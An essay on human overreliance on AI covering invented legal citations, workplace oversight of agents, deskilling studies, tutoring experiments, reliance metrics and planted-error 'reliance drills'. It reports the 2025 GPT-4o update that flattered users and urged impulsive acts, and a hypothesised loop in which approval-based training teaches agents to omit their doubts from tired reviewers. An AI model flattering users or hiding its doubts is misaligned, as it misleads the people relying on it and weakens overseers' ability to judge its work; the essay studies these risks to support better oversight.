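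Looking up a case is easy, so a lawyer who cites an invented one is not a moral crumple zone in the way that a pilot with misleading instruments is. But the firm in *Mata* had made the error more likely. Its research service gave the lawyer only limited access to federal cases, which is partly why he turned to ChatGPT. The colleague who signed the brief could have caught the error, but he had not read the cases. A firm could fix both problems with a better subscription and a rule that whoever signs a brief must open every case it cites.

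### What employers can change

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's point about fading skills and attention to AI agents, and conclude that even a conscientious overseer will not stay effective without help. They recommend that employers enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks or between work with and without AI, and divide the supervision of long or risky jobs into shifts. They also want employers to assign overseers who know the subject, have a second person review consequential actions, drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and reward good oversight.

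Breaks, rotation and shifts address fatigue, and they don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired. They help little if the workload stays the same. A benefits officer who takes an extra half-hour break but must still process 80 claims will have less time to check each one. The only direct remedies for her are a lower target, more colleagues, or a rule that sends fewer claims to AI.

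Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who approves an output should not benefit from its approval. A sales manager whose bonus depends on a product launch has a reason not to examine the code closely. At Moltbook, this separation would have required a second person with the authority to delay the launch. Many small companies have nobody to spare for that role, which limits how much organisational measures can help people who build software alone with AI.

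A second reviewer can catch errors that the first misses, but the two may tend to miss the same ones. If each missed 30% of errors independently of the other, both would miss only 9%. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, tested pairs of students on a simulated flight task. In the first experiment, people with an automated aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while people without the aid missed 0.2 of the same six. Aided participants also followed an average of 3.9 of six wrong instructions, although they knew that their gauges were always right. But over all 100 events, they responded correctly more often than people without the aid (89 times compared with 84).

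The second experiment compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs, all of whom had the aid. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors. Instructing participants that they must verify the aid's messages made no difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each message. Explaining the two types of error to participants reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed just as many events.

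This doesn't show that second reviewers are useless, because both students watched the same screen, only one of them could press the buttons, and the other had 75 multiplication problems to work on. Many workplace reviews resemble this arrangement, though, with a busy colleague glancing at an answer that the AI system produced and the first reviewer approved. A second opinion should be worth more if the colleague judges the case before seeing either answer. That takes nearly as much work as deciding the case again, so an employer could justify it only for decisions where an error would do serious harm.

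Managers can also watch for signs of careless approval. Reviewers may have stopped reading if they spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same, or if they stop disagreeing as their shift goes on. Deployers could respond with a break or a rotation, and could plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse for performance ratings. Reviewers who know the software times them could also leave each page open longer without reading it.

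Most of these recommendations come from research on fatigue, automation and older kinds of software. Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people who supervise agents. They think employers will need several at once. Combining them makes sense if each removes a different cause of error, but it will also make it harder to tell which ones work.

### Working without AI

Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to require regular work without AI. The best-known evidence that skills fade comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find growths in the bowel by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The clinics then used the software on some days and not on others.

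The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier patients and 22.4% of the 648 later patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of such a decline among clinicians.

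But the drop in detection may have had causes other than AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that the records don't show. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the drop remained. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025) nevertheless thinks other differences between the groups probably affected the result. She also notes that the study has no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the endoscope, which can strongly affect how many growths they find. The clinics with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest drops, as one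 would expect if those rates were high partly by luck.

The examinations *with* AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the original 28.4%, though this difference could be chance. AI raised detection in most randomised trials, so one would expect a higher rate. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or perhaps the doctors had become less attentive in general and the software made up for only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that Romańczyk was surprised by the results and attributed them partly to overreliance.

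If AI did cause the decline, the study gives employers less reason to hope that regular unaided work will preserve skills. These doctors did 47% of their later examinations without AI, far more than most companies would allow, and their detection rate still fell. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so the doctors may have lost attention more than ability. In that case, they would need prompt feedback more than extra practice. Zhou's hospital has a programme that reports each doctor's detection rates and withdrawal times and helps those who find too little. A clinic with such a programme could notice a drop within months and investigate whether the software, the patients or the schedule caused it.

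## Whether either approach works without the other

Some measures against overreliance work alone. A court that forbids judges to use risk scores doesn't need better software, and a developer who stops a model from inventing precedents protects lawyers from that error even if their firms don't train them. The dispute is about cases where people keep using an AI system that is sometimes wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that regulation and education have limited effect in these cases without technical work. Technical fixes may also depend on institutions, because companies may not use them until someone outside forces them to.

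### Whether companies will act without outside pressure

A company that reduces overreliance risks annoying its users. Participants in the cognitive forcing experiment tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, and people who saw a chatbot express doubt in the first person were less willing to use it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that sycophantic models took the user's side more often than human judges did, and that users preferred these models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more.

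Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month, and a new checking step drives away 30 of them, so the company loses $600 a month. If the step prevents ten errors a month that would have cost people $200 each, it saves them $2,000. But the company benefits only if customers notice this and stay or pay more because of it, and they may not notice errors that never happened. However, most of the evidence on what users like comes from single sessions, and someone who finds a hedge irritating today may value it after it has saved them from a mistake.

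In April 2025, commercial incentives pushed OpenAI both towards and away from sycophancy. On 25 April the company updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It had been training its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also promised to change its training methods and the model's standing instructions to make it less sycophantic.

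User feedback had helped make the model worse, so the worry about incentives has some basis in practice. Yet OpenAI reversed course within three days, probably in part because of press attention. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, called the episode a big story and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it.

Public pressure worked quickly here because anyone could see the flattery and post a screenshot of it. Users can't easily see that a model is slightly too confident about drug interactions, so they don't post screenshots of that. Withdrawing the update also only restored the previous version. OpenAI described the update as "noticeably more sycophantic" than that version, which doesn't establish how sycophantic the previous version was. OpenAI's later safety tests for emotional reliance suggest that its interest in the subject outlasted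 the news coverage, whatever the reason.

Liability could cover errors that never make the news, because a court can examine harm that nobody else noticed. But in *Mata* the judge fined the lawyers and their firm, not the company behind ChatGPT. Chatbot companies tell users that the system can make mistakes and to check important information. Mitchell and colleagues complain that users are now responsible for almost all the oversight but lack the means to do it. As long as users, rather than developers, are penalized for the errors, liability gives developers little reason to prevent them.

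Business customers may push harder for accuracy. A law firm that loses clients over invented cases has good reason to pay extra for a research tool that doesn't invent any, and it can test several tools before buying one. This pressure is weaker when the errors harm someone other than the buyer. A benefits agency that wrongly refuses claims may save money until the claimants appeal. The pressure also depends on whether the buyer measures errors or only speed. Green's proposal that agencies justify an algorithm before adopting it would require them to measure errors. Demand for accuracy therefore depends partly on how customers are organised and what they are held accountable for.

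Companies will probably fix mistakes that embarrass them or lose them customers, even if no law requires it. The case for outside pressure is much stronger for mistakes that users don't notice and that harm other people, such as the missing access rules at Moltbook.

### Whether lessons fail when the product invites overreliance

Ibrahim and colleagues claim that education brings diminishing returns when a product encourages overreliance. They cite only one work for this, *From Awareness to Action* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which studies manipulative design on shopping, video and social media sites. One of its examples is that Amazon makes its "Buy Now" button more prominent than "Add to Cart", which may lead people to buy things without looking at the total.

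Lu and colleagues held design workshops with 12 people, then gave 15 others a browser extension for two weeks. The extension pointed out 13 manipulative designs on five websites, explained how each one worked, and offered ways to change it, such as giving Amazon's two buttons the same colour. The researchers included the changes because earlier research had found that people who are aware of a manipulative design can't necessarily resist it. That finding is the closest support for Ibrahim and colleagues' claim.

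The study by Lu and colleagues can't show that lessons about AI lose their effect, and its results, if anything, point the other way. Participants reported that the explanations helped them recognise similar designs on sites the extension didn't cover, and some said they had become more cautious. But the study did not set out to measure changes in behaviour, had no comparison group, and did not look at chatbots. It does make it plausible that a warning is not enough against a product built to steer people.

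It isn't obvious that lessons about AI do less good when a chatbot is built to please. Suppose people accept 80 out of 100 wrong answers from such a chatbot and 40 out of 100 from a more candid one. A lesson that halves both figures prevents 40 errors with the first chatbot and 20 with the second, although more errors remain with the first. The lesson would prevent fewer errors with the first chatbot only if it were much less effective there, reducing the 80 to, say, 70. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to one chatbot or the other and, separately, to a lesson or no lesson. None of the trials of AI lessons in Estonia, France and elsewhere compared two products in this way.

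### A school that changed the chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the best-known experiment on changing the product inside an institution. The experiment compared two chatbots, both built on GPT-4, in maths lessons for nearly a thousand pupils in three year groups at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023.

Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths curriculum. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, pupils solved practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. During practice, one group of classes had only their textbooks and notes. A second group also had an ordinary chatbot instructed to help the pupil solve the problem. A third group had a tutoring version instructed to give hints but never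 the full solution. Its instructions also contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, with advice on how to respond to each.

The scores in the table are out of 100. The scores for the two chatbots are the average for the classes without AI plus the estimated effects.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot as well | 42.1 | 26.7 |
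| Tutoring version as well | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did much better during practice than the classes without AI, but 17% worse in the exam. Those with the tutoring version did better still during practice, and their exam results were about the same as those of the classes without AI.

Pupils' most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues asked it this ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Their estimates imply that the chatbot raised practice scores by about 36 points on problems it always got right, and lowered them by about 9 points on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. Simple arithmetic errors, which pupils should have been able to spot, lowered scores about as much as errors in reasoning. Many pupils were evidently overrelying on the chatbot by copying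 its answers without checking them.

Copying also explains the exam results better than the chatbot's errors do. If the chatbot's wrong reasoning had misled pupils, they should have done especially badly on the exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong, but Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign of this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that trials of this kind randomly assign pupils to an interface, not to a way of thinking, so they don't directly establish that a change in thinking caused the result.

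Both versions used the same model, so the difference in exam results came from the instructions and the material in them. The tutor's design prevented the harm, but it depended on the school. Teachers wrote the solutions and the lists of mistakes, and in every session a teacher and another member of staff made sure that nobody opened a different website. A pupil doing homework could have closed the tutor and asked ChatGPT for the answer. The school also chose the tutor for its pupils, who had little reason to choose it themselves because those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learnt less.

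The experiment supports the ceiling argument less than it first seems to, because the classes without AI did as well in the exam as those with the tutor. If the school cared only about exam results, it could have protected them by not handing out laptops. Technical work became necessary once the school wanted pupils to both use AI and keep learning. Bastani and colleagues didn't test whether a lesson on studying with the ordinary chatbot would have prevented the harm.

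### What newer models and later experiments change

GPT-4 in 2023 was poor at these problems, and current models would give pupils far fewer wrong answers to copy. But if copying caused the harm, greater accuracy would not necessarily help them in the exam. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 349 people solved 11 fraction problems with GPT-5's help and then three more without it, while 318 others solved all 14 unaided. The people who had used AI persisted less and did worse on their own.

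Other experiments have found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use ordinary AI tools, mainly ChatGPT, scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an immediate test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, though that could be chance (p = 0.068). Students with AI also broke the rules more often during the first test, which may account for about a fifth of their initial lead, but nobody broke them in the second.

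Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments with students. Using AI raised students' later unaided scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), enough to move an average student to about the 58th percentile. This average covers both ordinary chatbots and specially designed tutors. Even so, the loss in the Turkish school is not the usual result when students use AI.

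Study time may explain part of the disagreement. In the college experiment, both groups spent nearly all the available time working, but outside a laboratory, students can use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes cite research by Strömberg and colleagues on Chinese secondary pupils, in which the AI users who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. Those who took as long as pupils without AI did equally well. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), based on records from a commercial maths platform, reports that AI reduced both study time and learning. Four of its authors work for the company that owns the platform. Schools can set aside supervised time for pupils to keep working after the homework is done, which a chatbot can't easily make them do.

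How students use AI also seems to matter. In the college experiment, students who had ChatGPT write for them submitted much better essays, but they had no advantage when they wrote without AI a week later. This is weak evidence by itself, because only about half a dozen students used ChatGPT purely this way, and they chose to do so rather than being assigned to.

Better evidence comes from six experiments listed by Contractor and Reyes, in which researchers steered randomly chosen learners towards using AI for help instead of answers. Two of the experiments changed the chatbot. The tutoring version in Turkey led to better exam results than the ordinary one, but Bassner and colleagues found that a tutor designed to support learning did no better than ChatGPT. The other four kept the same AI tool and changed the guidance or rules for using it. Three of them raised later scores, using written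 guidance (Gallegos), a structured series of prompts (Hou and colleagues) and compulsory note-taking (Kreijkes and colleagues). In the fourth, Franco and colleagues found that written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores.

Six experiments are too few to rank the two approaches, and they measured learning, not how often people accept wrong answers. Still, education succeeded in three of the four experiments that tried it with an unmodified product, which suggests that it can work without changes to the product. Education may be able to achieve less with a chatbot that flatters its users more than these did, but nobody has measured this.

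Schools can also combine the two. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a British trial, a tutoring model supervised by human tutors helped pupils correct their misconceptions as effectively as human tutors alone did. No group used the model unsupervised, so the trial can't show how much the supervision contributed.

### A programme for developers and employers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI agents need help from both developers and employers, and that neither kind is enough alone. Employers can help through breaks, rotation, work without AI and the other measures described in the previous section. Developers can help through their choices about what an agent shows its user and when.

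Besides cognitive forcing, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent stop before an action with serious consequences. It would then either offer the user several options instead of a single one to approve, or ask what evidence would change their mind. To save the user's attention for these moments, developers would define in advance what the agent may do without approval and let ordinary software check anything that requires no judgement. The agent would also group related actions for the user to review together, although one careless click would then approve more of them.

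One argument links the employer's working conditions to the developer's training data. Developers judge agents partly by how often users approve their work, and may also train on those approvals. Suppose an agent ends some plans with a list of doubts and others with a confident summary. An alert reviewer reads both kinds and approves the sound plans, but a tired one approves the confident plans and sends back the others because they look unfinished. If the developer treats every approval as a success, training will teach the agent to leave out its doubts, even if nobody intends that. The next reviewer then has less information for judging the plans and approves even more of them.

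Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk, not as something they have observed. The GPT-4o update is a partial precedent, since short-term user feedback pushed that model towards flattery, though not because the users were tired. As with thumbs-up ratings, developers can avoid the problem by not training on raw approvals. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to audit approvals against independent measures of how well people are checking, and to watch whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire.

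They also respond to the view that better explanations and activity logs will be enough. They agree that better tools are necessary, but give two reasons why tools won't suffice. The first is that a person needs judgement to use an explanation, and using agents weakens that judgement. This argument depends on how much skill and attention people lose, which the colonoscopy study and similar studies leave uncertain. Some tools also require very little judgement, such as the maze line that turned blue after crossing a wall.

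Their second reason is stronger. No interface can fully make up for hours of continuous approvals or for a reviewer who doesn't understand the work. A developer can reduce the number of approvals, and software could even lock the screen to force a break. But if the benefits officer still has to process 80 claims a day, the break leaves her less time for each one. Only her employer can lower the target or give the job to somebody better qualified.

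The employer and the developer depend on each other. An employer can't choose which of an agent's actions need approval if the product requires approval for everything or nothing, and it can't plant errors in the output to test reviewers if the software doesn't allow it. The developer sees only that someone clicked "approve". To learn whether that person had read the plan, it would need information from the workplace, such as how many planted errors the same reviewer caught around that time.

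## Whether overreliance can be measured

Researchers can measure overreliance by counting the planted errors that a reviewer catches, but they also use several other measures, which can give very different figures for the same decisions. Whether or not the law needs such figures, anyone who wants to know if a new interface, a course or a lower workload has reduced overreliance must first choose which measure to use.

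Asking people how much they trust an AI is the cheapest way to measure reliance, but not a good one. In an experiment that Sun describes, people who said they trusted the AI more also tended to follow its advice more, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Many researchers therefore observe decisions instead, though they disagree about how to score them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten judged people by their final decisions, ten also considered each person's answer before seeing the advice, and two classified the AI's influence as helpful or harmful.

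### One reviewer, several figures

Suppose a reviewer makes 200 yes-or-no decisions, first alone and then again after seeing an AI system's advice. The AI is right in 160 of them.

| | Decisions | Reviewer right alone | Reviewer right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 160 | 100 | 145 |
| **AI wrong** | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| **Total** | 200 | 120 (60%) | 153 (76.5%) |

The reviewer corrects 45 of 60 mistakes when the advice is right, but gives up 12 of 20 right answers when it is wrong. When the advice matches the first answer, the reviewer always keeps that answer. Accuracy rises from 60% to 76.5%, but the AI alone would have been right 80% of the time.

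The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

*agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions*

The reviewer's final decision matches correct advice 145 times and wrong advice 32 times, for an agreement rate of 177 out of 200, or 88.5%. Researchers measure overreliance using only the wrong advice, which the reviewer accepts in 32 of 40 cases (80%).

The switch fraction leaves out decisions in which the person already agreed with the AI:

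*switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ first answers that differed from the advice*

The reviewer's first answer differs from the advice in 80 decisions, and the reviewer switches in 57 of them (71%). When the advice is wrong, the reviewer switches in 12 of 20 cases (60%).

The reviewer therefore accepts wrong advice 80% of the time when measured by agreement and 60% when measured by switching. The difference comes from 20 decisions in which the reviewer and the AI made the same mistake. Agreement includes them because the reviewer's final answer matched the AI's wrong advice, while switching excludes them because the reviewer had chosen that answer before seeing the advice. A hospital that wants to protect patients should use the 80%, since a wrong answer does the same harm whether or not the advice caused it. The 60% is the better figure for studying how often people abandon right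 answers because of the AI's advice.

Even the 60% may understate the AI's influence. A reviewer who is unsure of a wrong answer might have looked again if the AI hadn't confirmed it, and the switch fraction doesn't count any harm from that confirmation.

Papers also use the same name for different calculations. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates the switch fraction as above, dividing the number of switches by the number of initial disagreements. Raees and Papangelis describe it as the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. If that means all decisions, the reviewer's figure is 57 out of 200, or 28.5% instead of 71%.

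For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

If someone guesses that a jar holds 400 jellybeans, sees the AI's estimate of 600 and settles on 550, they have moved three quarters of the way to the AI's estimate, so the weight they gave its advice is 0.75. In a yes-or-no decision, people either switch to the AI's answer or don't, so the weight is 1 or 0, and its average is the fraction of times they switch (the switch fraction).

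Giving the AI's advice a high weight can be reasonable. If the person and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best estimate is halfway between theirs, so the ideal weight is 0.5. Even a low weight can make an estimate worse. Suppose a jar holds 500 jellybeans, a person first guesses 400, and the AI suggests 6,000. If the person moves only a tenth of the way toward the AI's number, they end up at 960, which is much further from the truth than their first guess.

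### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose reporting two figures together:

*relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice*

*relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice*

The reviewer scores 45 out of 60 (75%) on the first measure and 8 out of 20 (40%) on the second. Like the switch fraction, both measures leave out decisions in which the AI's advice matched the person's initial answer. Schemmer and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

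Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on accepting right advice and 0% on rejecting wrong advice, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. A person who switches to the AI's answer at random in 70% of disagreements will score about 70% and 30%. The two scores add up to about 100% in all three cases, so a higher sum suggests that the person can tell right advice from wrong. The reviewer's sum is 115%, only slightly better than chance.

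This sum leads to a different conclusion about the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced the two measures. In it, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the reviews were chosen so that the AI was right about half of them. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. People therefore switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they could hardly tell the two apart and mostly kept their first answers. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 71.9% to mean that people could recognise wrong advice quite well. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9% while relative self-reliance barely changed (69.5%), so these participants were somewhat better than chance at telling right advice from wrong.

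A single figure for reliance would hide the difference between adopting right advice and abandoning right answers. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led people to adopt right advice more often than explanations that pointed out features of the case. But they also led people to abandon right answers more often than no explanation did. The examples would seem helpful or harmful depending on which figure a designer looked at.

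An overall score for appropriate reliance can improve even when people are no better at judging advice. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow its advice five percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. The share of decisions in which people rely on the AI appropriately, by following right advice or overriding wrong advice, then rises by three points. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, which is not a significant difference. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

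### Relying too much or choosing badly

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. This distinction resolves a contradiction in the results of some experiments. People with AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more, but their individual decisions show that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should follow it less.

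One way to measure overreliance is to compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always makes the best choice between the person's first answer and the AI's. A person's reliance level is the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two differ, which is the same as the switch fraction. People overrely if their level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, and underrely if it is lower. On this definition, overreliance describes a series of decisions, not any single decision.

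The reviewer and the AI were both wrong in 20 of the 200 decisions, so choosing perfectly between their answers would yield only 180 right decisions (90%). It would also mean following the AI in 60 of the 80 disagreements (75%). The reviewer followed it in 71%, so by this measure the reviewer slightly underrelied on the AI, despite accepting most of its wrong advice.

Guo and colleagues then ask how well the ideal decision-maker could do at the reviewer's own reliance level. Following the AI in only 57 disagreements, but always the right ones, would yield 177 right decisions (88.5%). The reviewer's total loss of 13.5 percentage points therefore has two parts:

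- The reliance loss, from following the AI too rarely or too often, is 90% − 88.5% = 1.5 points.
- The discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases, is 88.5% − 76.5% = 12 points.

To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that choosing between the two answers could gain over always following the AI. Always following the AI yields 80% and perfect choices yield 90%, so the maximum gain is ten points and the divided losses are 0.15 and 1.2. The second is greater than 1 because the reviewer did worse than the AI alone.

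The reviewer overrode the AI 23 times. Only eight of those overrides corrected a wrong answer. The other 15 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so the reviewer made seven fewer right decisions than the AI.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used LSAT questions. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to improve decisions because they made people overrely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt much more. Making people warier of the AI would therefore have done almost nothing to improve their decisions, while showing them which answers to doubt could have helped a lot.

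The method's weak point is its ideal decision-maker, who can reach 90% only if something in every case shows whether the person or the AI is right. If nothing does, the best policy is to follow the AI in all 80 disagreements, and the most anyone can expect is 80%. The reviewer's loss is then 3.5 points instead of 13.5. Guo and colleagues estimate the ideal in two ways. One treats every case as unique, which overstates how well anyone could do, and the other groups similar cases, which gives a more cautious figure. They say that both support their conclusions, but a company that reports only the first could blame its reviewers for missing errors that nobody could have detected.

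### What happens when people answer first

Nearly all the measures above require people to give their own answer before they see the AI's, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. But answering first is also a cognitive forcing step, so it may reduce the overreliance that researchers are trying to measure. People who see the AI's answer immediately, as most do at work, may accept more of its errors.

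Fogliato and colleagues compared two procedures in an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, and found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues think this conclusion may need to be reexamined, because an ideal decision-maker would have done better in one group than in the other.

Researchers can estimate how much wrong AI advice affects people's accuracy by giving the same cases to a second group without AI. If people without AI are right in 50% of the cases where the AI errs, and people with AI are right in 20%, the wrong advice has lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points in those cases. This method shows the average effect but can't identify which people the AI misled.

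The choice of participants is another limitation. Twenty of the 22 experiments used mostly lay people or online workers, and about a third used a simulated AI. These experiments can show that one interface works better than another for those participants, but a hospital can't assume that its doctors will accept the same share of the AI's errors.

### Conversations, drafts and personal advice

A long conversation with a chatbot may have no first answer, no single piece of advice and no right answer to compare against. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that argues for two options and recommends one. If the user accepts its argument but chooses the other option, none of the measures above shows whether the user relied on the chatbot. They propose several replacements, which work better for some uses than for others.

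One proposed way to measure reliance in writing and code is to see how much of the AI's output people keep. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, and semantic similarity estimates how close two texts are in meaning. Both measure how much text people adopt, which isn't the same as overreliance. Suppose a chatbot drafts a letter to a patient and gets one dose wrong. A doctor who checks every line and corrects only the dose has barely changed the letter, so she appears to rely heavily on the AI. A colleague who rewrites every sentence but keeps the wrong dose appears independent.

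Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest recording which parts of an output people accept. If the letter contains 20 statements and two are wrong, a researcher can count how many wrong ones the doctor keeps and how many right ones she removes. This applies the agreement rate to each statement, and it is the most promising of the replacement measures for factual text. Somebody still has to check all 20 statements, and the count won't include anything the letter should have mentioned but didn't.

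One proposal for measuring overreliance in conversations is to track how the chatbot influences the user from turn to turn, for instance whether an early suggestion anchors later decisions. Researchers can't establish this from logs alone, because a user who repeats the chatbot's idea may have had it already. They could randomly vary the early suggestion and see whether later decisions change with it. This would reveal influence, but they would still need another standard to decide whether it was harmful.

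Ibrahim and colleagues want that standard to come from outcomes, such as whether users achieved their goal and stayed well. They would call a person's reliance on a model appropriate if it led to the desired outcome, and overreliance if it didn't. This avoids the need for a right answer, but it fails to separate good judgement from luck. By this definition, a man who puts his savings into a share that a chatbot recommended has relied on it appropriately if the price goes up, while a patient who follows a chatbot's sound advice and fails to recover has overrelied.

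The definition also leaves out what would have happened otherwise. If the patient would have done worse without the advice, following it was no mistake. A better test would compare how people with access to a chatbot and similar people without it are doing weeks or months later. Researchers can and should run such trials for career advice or loneliness, but the trials would measure the average effect of access and wouldn't show whether a particular person was wrong to take the chatbot's advice about leaving a partner.

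The last group of substitute measures covers checking, such as whether users open sources or ask follow-up questions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that high reliance with little checking may be a sign of overreliance. Developers could measure this in ordinary use because nobody needs to know the right answer. But an expert may recognise a correct answer without opening a source, and a user who opens one may not read it.

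Another proposed measure plots how often people accept answers against how often those answers are right. If people accept 90% of the answers from a category in which the AI is nearly always right, and 88% from one in which it is right half the time, they are barely adjusting to its reliability. A company could draw this curve for legal citations or drug doses, where it can check a sample of the answers, but not for advice on whether to have children, where it can't.

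### Planting errors at work

An organisation often doesn't know which of an AI system's outputs are wrong, but it can test for overreliance by deliberately adding mistakes and checking whether users reject them. Researchers do this in experiments, such as the trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations do it routinely, through secret "reliance drills". The paper compares these drills to phishing simulations, in which companies send fake scam emails to their own staff. Airports likewise insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

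The organisation first chooses a mistake that is serious but not obvious. It can then edit an output by hand or instruct the model to mislead the user. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to give a false answer with a convincing explanation. The model attributed an unusual heart sound to the wrong heart defect, although it usually answered that question correctly.

Next, the organisation weighs realism against risk. An unannounced drill during normal work best shows how people behave, but it is safe only if someone can stop the mistake from causing harm. For nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a training environment. After the drill, the organisation checks for harm, including stress among staff, and then acts on the result, perhaps starting with a warning and moving on to a training course. If many people miss the same mistakes, it might change the work process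 or remove the AI.

One proposed drill involves doctors who send patients emails drafted by AI. About one draft in a thousand would contain a planted medical error, which the software would stop the doctor from sending. Doctors could suspend the drills in an emergency. A doctor who sends 20 emails a day would see about five planted errors a year. If she missed two of the five, her true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%. A hospital with 200 such doctors would get about 1,000 results a year and could estimate the overall rate to within a few percentage points. Drills this rare are therefore much better for finding out whether a workplace has a problem than for identifying which doctors need training.

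Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and report 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which they missed 20. This estimate is only reliable if planted and real errors are equally hard to notice. A model told to lie may produce errors that are cruder or more persuasive than its accidental ones.

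Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A medical student who fails a drill may not meet that definition, because he might have got the diagnosis wrong without AI too, so Hunter and colleagues describe people who fail as only "potentially" overreliant. Passing doesn't show appropriate reliance either, because someone who rejects all AI output passes every drill. Organisations should therefore also count how often reviewers reject sound output.

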